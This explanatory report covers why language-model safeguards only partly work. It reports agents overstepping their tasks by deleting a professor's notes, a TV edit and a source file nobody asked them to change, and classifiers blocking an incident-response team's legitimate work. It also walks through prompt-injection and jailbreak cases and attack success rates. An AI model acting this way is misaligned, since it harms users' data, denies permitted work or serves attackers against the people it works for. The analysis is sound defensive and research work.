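# What partial safety in language models requires of developers, security teams and deploying organisations

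## Why the safety of a deployed language model is only partial

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from very large collections of text. Chat assistants, search tools, coding programs and customer-service systems now run on such models. Some of these systems are agents, in which software connects the model to tools for actions such as sending email, running code or changing records.

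Three groups share most of the work of keeping deployed language models safe. Model developers train a model and release it or sell access to it. Deployers are organisations that use a model in their own products or operations, such as a bank with a chat assistant. Security practitioners assess, build or run protections for systems, as employees or consultants. All three groups depend on safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model or the system around it from causing harm, including training, filters and permissions.

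Existing safeguards prevent a good deal of harm but sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, judged current risk management techniques to be "improving but insufficient". Safeguards fail partly because of how developers build them and partly because of how language models process text.

### How developers make a model safer

After its first training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or harmless. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they liked more probable. This is how a model learns to refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The refusal is a tendency spread over billions of numerical settings rather than a rule written in code.

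The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that human approval is a flawed proxy for good behaviour, because raters make mistakes and models trained on their ratings sometimes flatter the user. Training also cannot cover every situation. Researchers have found chatbots more likely to act harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data. To close such gaps, developers use red teaming, in which people or programs attack the model with permission, and then train the model on the attacks that worked. This fixes only failures that somebody has already found. One public effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

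Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker succeeds. The rate depends heavily on whether the attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker revised them in response to the defence. Developers publish test results and known weaknesses in a document called a system card.

Refusal training teaches a model what it should not do for anyone. Developers also train models to rank instructions by where they come from. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe the order used by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. System messages from OpenAI come first, then messages from the developer who builds an application on the model, then the user's messages, and last whatever a tool returns, such as the text of a web page. Going down this order, each role's instructions narrow the set of responses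 the model may give. If a role's instructions permit none of the responses still allowed, they have no effect. For example, when a system message forbids revealing a PIN and a user asks for it, the model should refuse.

A model's ranking of instructions is one more trained tendency, unlike an operating system's permission system, where software checks a person's rights before it opens a file. The ranking is also hard to train. A model may break it simply because it is poor at following instructions, many conflicts are subtle, and a model can score well by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues designed simple tasks that a short program could grade, and had an attacking model refine its attempts during training. The trained model clearly improved, but it still failed in roughly one case in eight when human red teamers adapted to it.

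Classifiers form another layer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes them as smaller automated systems that examine requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that they miss some harmful content and block some harmless work. A developer can catch more harmful content by widening the "safety margin", so that a request must look very clearly safe to get through, but this also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate legitimate users. In September 2026 Anthropic again chose a wide margin for the successor, Fable 5.1, and expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses.

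A gap in a model's safeguards can affect people who had no part in finding it. In June 2026, days after the release of Fable 5, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards, and imposed export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July, leaving customers without it for more than two weeks. Anthropic's own tests indicated that several weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. A new classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms in routine coding.

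Developers also check account records for patterns of misuse and can close accounts. Some misuse is difficult to detect, and developers sometimes act against safety researchers whose tests resemble abuse. These measures work only on services the developer runs, so they can't stop someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware.

Defence in depth means stacking imperfect layers so that one can catch what another misses. Anthropic says the combination makes Fable 5 very difficult to misuse, but also that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. Stacking helps more when the layers fail independently. A wording that gets past the main model may well get past a classifier with similar training, in which case two layers offer little more protection than one.

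### Four kinds of failure

Language model failures differ in who causes the harm and in which safeguards can help. People often call all of them "jailbreaks", which hides these differences.

Strictly, a jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, someone might ask a chat assistant how to make fireworks at home, be refused, and then find a wording that gets the instructions. The user is the attacker, and refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring are all meant to counter such users. Some jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

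Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, email, document or tool result. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. A message from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the assistant gathers sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. Refusal training helps less here because forwarding email is an ordinary task. Closing the account would punish the user, who has done nothing wrong.

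OpenAI has called prompt injection a long-term security challenge and compared it to online scams that target people. About two months after releasing its agent-driven browser, Atlas, the company conceded in a post reported by Fortune (2025) that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Customisation can also remove a model's safety. If an insurer fine-tunes a model on its own claims letters to teach it the house style, the model may answer dangerous requests that the original refused, even though every letter is harmless. The developer's system card would then no longer describe how the insurer's model behaves. According to earlier research cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), 100 harmless examples can be enough to weaken safety severely, and screening for toxic content finds nothing to remove. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites studies in which the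 choice of harmless examples affected the damage to safety.

The remaining kind of failure can happen without an attacker or any change to the model. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked a Claude agent to renumber pages. The agent deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

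Such damage is easy to overlook when the agent also does what the user asked. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this "harmful success" in *VeriHarm-Bench*. In one test, an agent had to append one file to another with a script that would not add the same material twice if run again. The agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. Leading agents completed about 95% of the test tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm in question. The researchers had selected tasks on which weaker agents had already done damage, so these figures don't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary work. They do show that checking whether a task was completed can miss the harm. A filter that searches for hostile text would also miss it, because these tasks contain none.

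### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection has a structural cause, which is easiest to explain by comparison with an older attack called SQL injection. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into a form, such as a surname, directly into an SQL command. An attacker can then type SQL instead of a surname, and the database will execute it. Security professionals have known about this attack for nearly 30 years.

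Parameterised queries fix SQL injection. The program sends the database a command containing a blank and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for that blank. The database engine then treats the text as data, whatever it contains. If an attacker types a complete command into the form's customer name field, the database only searches for a customer with that name.

Many practitioners expect something similar for language models. David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that this expectation is dangerous. The article's example is a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate's CV looks ordinary to a human reader but contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview.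 The model receives the recruiter's instruction, the work history and the hidden text as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts what should come next from all of them together. It has no built-in equivalent of the blank in the parameterised query.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that text from application developers, users and outside documents deserves very different levels of trust but reaches the model in the same form. Developers can label the outside material and train the model to respect the labels. David C argues that such measures add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in. They make attacks less likely to succeed and are worth having. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless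 ways.

Better judgement lowers the rate at which language models fall for prompt injection, but today's models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which rules out SQL injection by design. A person reading a suspicious CV has no such safeguard either, and models' trained judgement keeps improving. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human employee, though using one will not always be feasible or affordable. It also reports that attacks have changed as models improved. Crude commands have given way to plausible business messages, and filtering these out is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The NCSC article says only that complete mitigation may never come. Deployers do not need to settle whether it will, because the models they use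 today can still fail.

### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

The same contrast applies to safeguards in general. Probabilistic controls, such as safety training and classifiers that flag attacks, work only some of the time. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software outside the model enforces, such as a permission or a spending limit. No prompt (text the model receives as input) can change it.

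OpenAI illustrates the difference with a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Customers sometimes lie to such workers or threaten them, and their employer expects some to succeed, so its payment system limits the refund. If the worker is an AI agent and the limit is $100, a customer who deceives it completely gets only $100, though the agent is no harder to deceive than it would be without the limit.

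Deterministic controls also have gaps, because software enforces only the rules somebody wrote. A limit on the size of each refund does not stop fifty false claims of $90 unless another rule counts them. Strict rules also remove some of what makes an agent useful. For example, an assistant that is barred from sending email cannot reply to messages. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends classifiers and similar measures as a complement to fixed limits. It also advises against relying on detection alone, because an injection that does little in a tightly confined agent could expose an organisation's data if the agent can read all the organisation's files and stored passwords.

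### Who controls which layer

No single organisation can apply all these controls. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, divides responsibility among five groups. Model developers assess a model's general risks, strengthen it against attack and help those downstream add safeguards. Deployers confine the agent, check its inputs and outputs, watch for abnormal behaviour and keep logs. They also apply least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Tool providers supply the tools and the harness, the software that manages a model's memory and passes its requests to tools. Third parties, such as shops and websites that an agent visits, may be able to detect what it is authorised to do. Users choose the task and grant permissions, and broader permissions increase the possible damage.

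The table applies this division to the layers of a typical agent.

| Layer | Who controls it | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and instruction priorities | Model developer; a deployer that fine-tunes the model can weaken them | Probabilistic |
| Input and output classifiers | Model developer; deployers can add their own | Probabilistic |
| Account monitoring | Whoever runs the service | Detection is probabilistic, closing an account is deterministic |
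| Harness | Tool provider or deployer | Mixed |
| Tool permissions and spending limits | Deployer and user, within what the tool provider offers | Deterministic |
| Access to files and networks | Deployer | Deterministic |
| Approval of important actions | User or the deployer's staff | The pause is deterministic, the person's judgement is not |
| Checks by websites and shops | Third parties | Varies |

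Most of the deterministic entries fall to deployers, largely because of what each party can access and change. A model developer cannot know that a particular mailbox holds a client's medical records, or that a shared folder is the only copy. The deployer can find out and change the permissions the same day, but it cannot retrain the model and must largely trust the developer's account of the model's weaknesses. A sceptic might still note that developers' own industry body drew up the division, which describes tool providers but gives them no specific duties.

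Deployers therefore need to plan for safeguards to fail and limit the damage a failure can do. David C suggests assuming the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to any tools connected to the model. An organisation that cannot tolerate the residual risk, meaning the danger left after all safeguards are in place, should consider whether the task suits a language model. The same planning covers accidents. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season and months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Baude's agent made a similar mistake with the lecture notes, but the files were still in Dropbox.

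## Estimating how often safeguards will fail

An organisation that plans for safeguards to fail needs some idea of how often they will. A bank whose assistant reads customers' emails, for example, would like to know whether to expect a successful prompt injection every week or every ten years. Developers, academics and government testers publish attack success rates, but few of these can go into a plan unchanged, because each rate depends on the attackers, the number of attempts and the scenarios tested. In one pair of tests from 2026, the same model's rate rose from under 3% to over 90% when only the attacker changed.

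### Why fixed test sets mislead

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed set of known attacks against it and count the successes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that a defence can do well on such a test and still fail against attacks adapted to it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published jailbreak and prompt-injection defences. The developers of most of these had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

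Adaptive attacks succeeded against quite different kinds of defence. Two defences that add instructions to the prompt had attack success rates as low as 1% on a standard set of attacks and above 95% against an adaptive attacker. For a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks beat three of four filtering classifiers more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. More than 500 people took part in an online red-teaming competition. On a selected group of scenarios, the fixed attacks never worked, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

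Fixed test sets mislead partly because their attacks are old. Developers have had the chance to train against these attacks since they worked on earlier models, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defence has learned to block those examples. Such a result would be more informative in most uses of machine learning, where new data usually resembles old data. Attackers, however, drop whatever fails and search for something the defence handles badly. A fixed test can still expose a defence that fails even against old attacks, but passing it is weak evidence of safety.

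Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers large computing budgets and, in some tests, information that an outsider would rarely get, such as a filter's confidence score. Their 90% figures therefore don't mean that nine in ten real attacks would succeed. The researchers also considered filters worth having, because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. For most deployments, the real rate probably lies between the originally reported figure and the new one, depending on who attacks.

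### Public competitions

Competitions give a better idea of what many motivated people can do with limited time. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs them on a public website where participants win money for making models misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early large contest. In one example, an assistant disclosed another patient's medical records. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts 62,000 vulnerabilities from its agent red teaming with Gray Swan. But a count of successes can't be converted into a failure rate without the number of attempts.

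*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both numbers for a later competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The attacker controlled one item that an agent would read during an ordinary task, such as an email, a file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The rate was 4.8% for agents using tools such as email or shopping systems, 3.1% for agents operating a graphical screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

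Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 looks much less secure by scenario, since participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37. The published rates also count only attacks that stayed hidden. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 took the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of cases, but many of those attacks left visible signs and were excluded. A deployer that would lose money whether or not the attack was hidden should plan with the higher figure.

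Other features of the contest push the rates up. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of how often agents will fail in real use.

In the competition, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. An organisation that uses models from several vendors may therefore find that the same attack works on more than one of them. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, as well as a three-week bug bounty in which people attack agents in the software that customers use.

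### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

Testers often measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of harmful request. According to Computer Weekly, the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

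The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on what the attacker wants. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's red-team lead described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A deployer worried about fraud or harassment therefore shouldn't use the biology figure. The lead credited developers' effort and investment for the improved resistance, since more capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

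Six hours of expert work will deter a curious teenager but is little effort for a criminal group. An attacker may also need to do the work only once, because people can reuse and share a universal jailbreak. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so computer time can now replace some of the expert work.

### Rates in recent system cards

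System cards are the main source of failure rates for models that organisations can buy, but some developers publish far more than others. When VentureBeat compared four developers in 2026, only Anthropic showed how its rates for prompt injection rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, based on known attacks, and Google published no such rate. The figures below come mostly from Anthropic because it publishes the most, and they are not evidence that its models fail more often.

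Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. It covers 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models. The table shows the probability that an attacker has succeeded by a given attempt.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
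| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

For Fable 5.1, most successes came in graphical computer use, where the model looks at a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. The success rate there was 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The best of the other developers' models had a success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

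These attacks form a fixed set, and its results go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, the model's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. By September the benchmark results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%.

Anthropic therefore also reports adaptive tests. In the coding and computer use tests, the attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan program that trains on the test scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each. The browser test is closer to a fixed set of attacks, since red teamers developed them against an older model. It allows ten attempts per scenario. The next table gives results without and then with Anthropic's extra safeguards against injection. These safeguards inspect what the model reads and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions.

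| Setting | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%, then 0% | 10 of 110, then 0 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 2.09%, then 0% | 7 of 110, then 0 |
| Graphical computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%, then 0.07% | 2 of 14, then 2 |
| Graphical computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18%, then 0.18% | 1 of 14, then 1 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, then 2.05% | 31 of 40, then 18 |
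| Coding, earlier attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68%, then 0.39% | 27 of 40, then 11 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, then 12.80% | 38 of 40, then 36 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93%, then 18.21% | 40 of 40, then 40 |

The last four rows cover the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the rate for the same Opus 5 model rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a picture of real attackers, who can't practise on the exact scenario and risk detection with every attempt.

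Fable 5.1's attack success rates in coding mostly reflect Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Customers who buy Fable 5.1 get both models, so the combined rate is the right one for planning.

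A setting's vulnerability to attack can change within months. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. In graphical computer use, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards. By September, coding had become more vulnerable than graphical computer use in Shade's tests, although graphical computer use was still the weak point on the Gray Swan benchmark.

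Rates also differ between models from the same developer and depend on how text reaches the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers but did worse than the larger Claude models on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, with one regression elsewhere. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model has become worse at resisting malicious instructions in text that users paste in. When an employee pastes a supplier's email into a chat, the risk may therefore be higher than the rates for web pages and tools.

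Refusal rates also vary by setting. Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests in a chat test, but as a coding agent it refused 84.3% of malicious requests.

### From one attempt to many

Published rates often refer to a single attempt, but most attackers can try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent of each other, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is therefore:

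1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. The attempts needn't come from the same person. If an email assistant receives one malicious message a day from various strangers, and each has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one successful injection within a year is about 31%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 97%.

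The formula overstates the danger when failures cluster. In a test with 100 scenarios, attacks might always work in one scenario and never in the other 99. The average success rate is then 1%, and the formula gives a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts. But an attacker who faces one of these scenarios at random has a 1% chance of success, no matter how many attempts they make.

The same effect appears in real results, but it is weaker. The first row below uses rates for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the other rows use rates from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1.

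| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding, earlier attacker, with safeguards | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% of scenarios |
| Sonnet 5, coding, earlier attacker, no safeguards | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% of scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, browser, no safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% of scenarios |

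Where a developer publishes the rate after many attempts, a planner should use that rate instead of the formula. When successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios, an organisation whose own use of the model resembles one of them faces a higher rate than the published average. In the graphical computer-use test, all five successful attacks on Opus 5 were in one of the 14 scenarios. A company running that scenario would face a rate of 2.5% per attempt, 14 times the published average.

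The formula understates the danger when the attacker learns between attempts. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could see how an agent responded and adjust their attack. Their successes kept rising roughly in proportion to their attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

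Attackers can also reuse what they learn from one victim on the next. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Organisations that use the same model may therefore see no failures for a long time and then see them all in the same week.

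### When a test finds no failures

A test in which no attack succeeds puts an upper limit on the safeguard's failure rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that none of 300 independent attempts would succeed is 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 attempts without a success, a tester can therefore put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. After only 30 attempts without a success, the rate could still be as high as 10%.

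The upper bound on the failure rate depends on what counts as a trial. Fable 5.1's browser test with safeguards consisted of ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.3%. But ten attempts in one scenario are nearly repeats of the same trial. If only the scenarios count as independent, the bound is about 2.7%, which is the safer number for a company whose own scenario was not among the 110.

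Neither bound covers attacks unlike those in the test. The rule assumes that future attacks and tested ones are random samples from the same pool, but a real attacker deliberately looks for something different. In the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues' fixed attacks never worked, human attackers succeeded every time. Running more of the same fixed attacks would have pushed the bound closer to zero without stopping those people.

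The rule works better for accidents, since ordinary tasks don't adapt to a safeguard. If a firm gives an agent 300 typical invoices, checks everything the agent changed and finds no harm, it can estimate that the rate of harmful errors on similar invoices is below about 1%. At 2,000 invoices a month, that could still mean up to about 20 harmful errors every month.

### A range for planning

Attack success rates depend so much on the attacker that a plan should include at least two. For example, a software company might have a coding agent, running on Opus 5 with the extra safeguards, that reads bug reports from the public. The nearest published rates per attempt are 0.39% for the earlier attacker and 18.21% for the stronger one. If the company expects 20 malicious reports a year, the formula gives about an 8% chance of at least one successful attack at the earlier attacker's rate and about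 98% at the stronger attacker's.

The stronger attacker had practised on the test scenarios. An outsider could not practise on the company's own set-up, but could buy access to the same model and practise on that. The number of malicious reports is also a guess, and the company should replace it with a count from its own records once it has some. A range from 8% to 98% is too wide for pricing insurance, but even 8% is high enough that the company should decide in advance what happens when an attack succeeds.

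### Whether falling rates are enough

One reading of the evidence is that developers are gradually solving the problem. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection across coding, computer use and browsing. The Gray Swan rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between the two models. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, improved safeguards had cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. By September 2026, no attack in the browser test got past the safeguards on Fable 5.1. These tests differ too much to form a single trend, but together with the extra hours that expert jailbreakers now need, they show real progress.

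Lowering the rate at which attacks succeed makes each success more expensive for the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for one success. If each attempt costs a dollar in effort and computing, a success costs $100 when p is 1% and $1,000 when p is 0.1%. Many attackers will look for an easier target at that price.

The opposite reading is that any rate above zero is unacceptable where attackers can retry with almost no effort or expense, as they can with malicious emails. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand emails give the sender the same 63% chance of at least one success as a hundred emails at 1%. The rate may also jump when someone builds a better attacker, as happened with Opus 5 in coding.

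This second reading, which demands a failure rate of zero, usually asks too much. Employees fall for fraud too, and companies keep employing them because most mistakes are small or reversible. If an employee reads everything a drafting assistant writes before it goes out, each fall in the rate is a gain, and the company can reasonably use the assistant for more. Demanding zero makes more sense for an agent that can transfer money on the strength of an incoming email, because strangers can attack it as often as they like and the company may never recover what it loses. No published rate is low enough to justify that design, and the company would do better to stop the agent from making transfers alone.

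## What model developers should change in release, access and disclosure

A deployer can limit what a deceived agent is able to do, but only the model's developer can watch for attacks across all its customers, decide who gets a dangerous capability, or hold a model back. A developer that expects people to defeat its refusal training has to make these decisions before release, including whether to publish the model's weights, a step it can't reverse.

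### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that work alongside the model. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), developers use this list to generate large amounts of artificial training text, both harmful and harmless. The harmless text trains the classifiers not to block acceptable content. When a new threat appears, the developers can revise the list and generate new examples, which is much quicker than retraining the main model.

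The first version had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's request, and the output classifier read the model's answer as the model produced it, so it could cut off a dangerous answer partway through. The input classifier also looked for attempts to get around the output classifier. In Anthropic's automated tests, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against this system.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer such as "yes, but use twice as much" means little by itself. The new system also uses linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to numbers the model has already computed while answering, so they need very little extra computation.

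Most of the saving in computing comes from checking in two stages. A small classifier screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs much more computing. Suppose the second check would add 40% to the computing a conversation needs, the first adds 0.5%, and the first passes on 1% of conversations. The average addition is then 0.5% + (1% × 40%), or 0.9%. Anything the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so the developer should give the first a very low threshold for flagging. Its false alarms use a little more computing but don't cause a refusal unless the second classifier also flags the conversation.

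The table combines these results with cost and bounty figures from Anthropic.

| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more refusals of harmless requests | 0.05% of real traffic refused |
| Human attackers | One universal jailbreak in a public bounty programme | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours |

Both sets of results come from the company that built the classifiers. In the second test, an attack also counted as successful only if it got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. One that worked on three would not have counted, even though those three answers might be all a criminal needed. The fall in cost is still important, because a developer could plausibly call a 23.7% surcharge too expensive for its cheaper models, but that argument is hard to make at 1%.

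### What account monitoring adds

Account monitoring covers what a customer does over days or weeks, so it can reveal a harmful project that a classifier checking one conversation at a time would miss. It also lets the developer limit retries by closing accounts. If each jailbreak attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the developer closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, an attacker has about a 2% chance per account and needs about 50 accounts, on average, for one success. How much this deters attackers depends on how hard it is to open 50 accounts, so bans work better when the developer also checks identities.

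Monitoring after the event can use slower and more expensive methods than a classifier that must keep up with a live conversation. It comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it can show the developer which jailbreaks the classifiers missed. It also requires the developer to keep records of conversations for a while, and some customers will object.

Banning an account affects too many people when the account belongs to a deployer. If one visitor to a travel website keeps trying to jailbreak its assistant, closing the website's account would cut off every other visitor too. Developers should ask deployers to attach an anonymous identifier to each person's requests, so that either company can block only the person responsible.

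### Dangerous capabilities for verified users

Classifiers do worst where the same request can be innocent or criminal. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and allow benign ones, such as fixing known bugs. The two categories in between are low-risk uses, such as listing an organisation's public servers, and high-risk uses, such as breaking into a network to test it. Professional testers routinely do this with the owner's permission, but the text of a request doesn't reliably show whether the person has it. Anthropic therefore blocks the high-risk category until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.

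Developers can release a model in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them without human help. By May, Anthropic and these partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

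OpenAI's trusted access programme depends more on applications. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less, to vetted users. Its terms make customers responsible for their credentials. If misuse of a customer's approved access harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt.

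Choosing members by their importance, as Anthropic did, directs scarce access to where a flaw would hurt the most people. But it leaves out people such as a two-person team maintaining obscure software or a consultant who looks after a dozen small hospitals. Verification can reach them, although unlimited liability may deter the small organisations that verification is meant to include.

### When restrictions stop defenders

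These restrictions hindered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when an autonomous AI system attacked it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with a leading American model, but the provider's safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes Hugging Face's complaint that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

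Hugging Face did not name the American model. Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not intended to block, but accepts that some mistaken blocks will occur. A written exemption is little help to a responder during an attack if the classifier blocks their work anyway.

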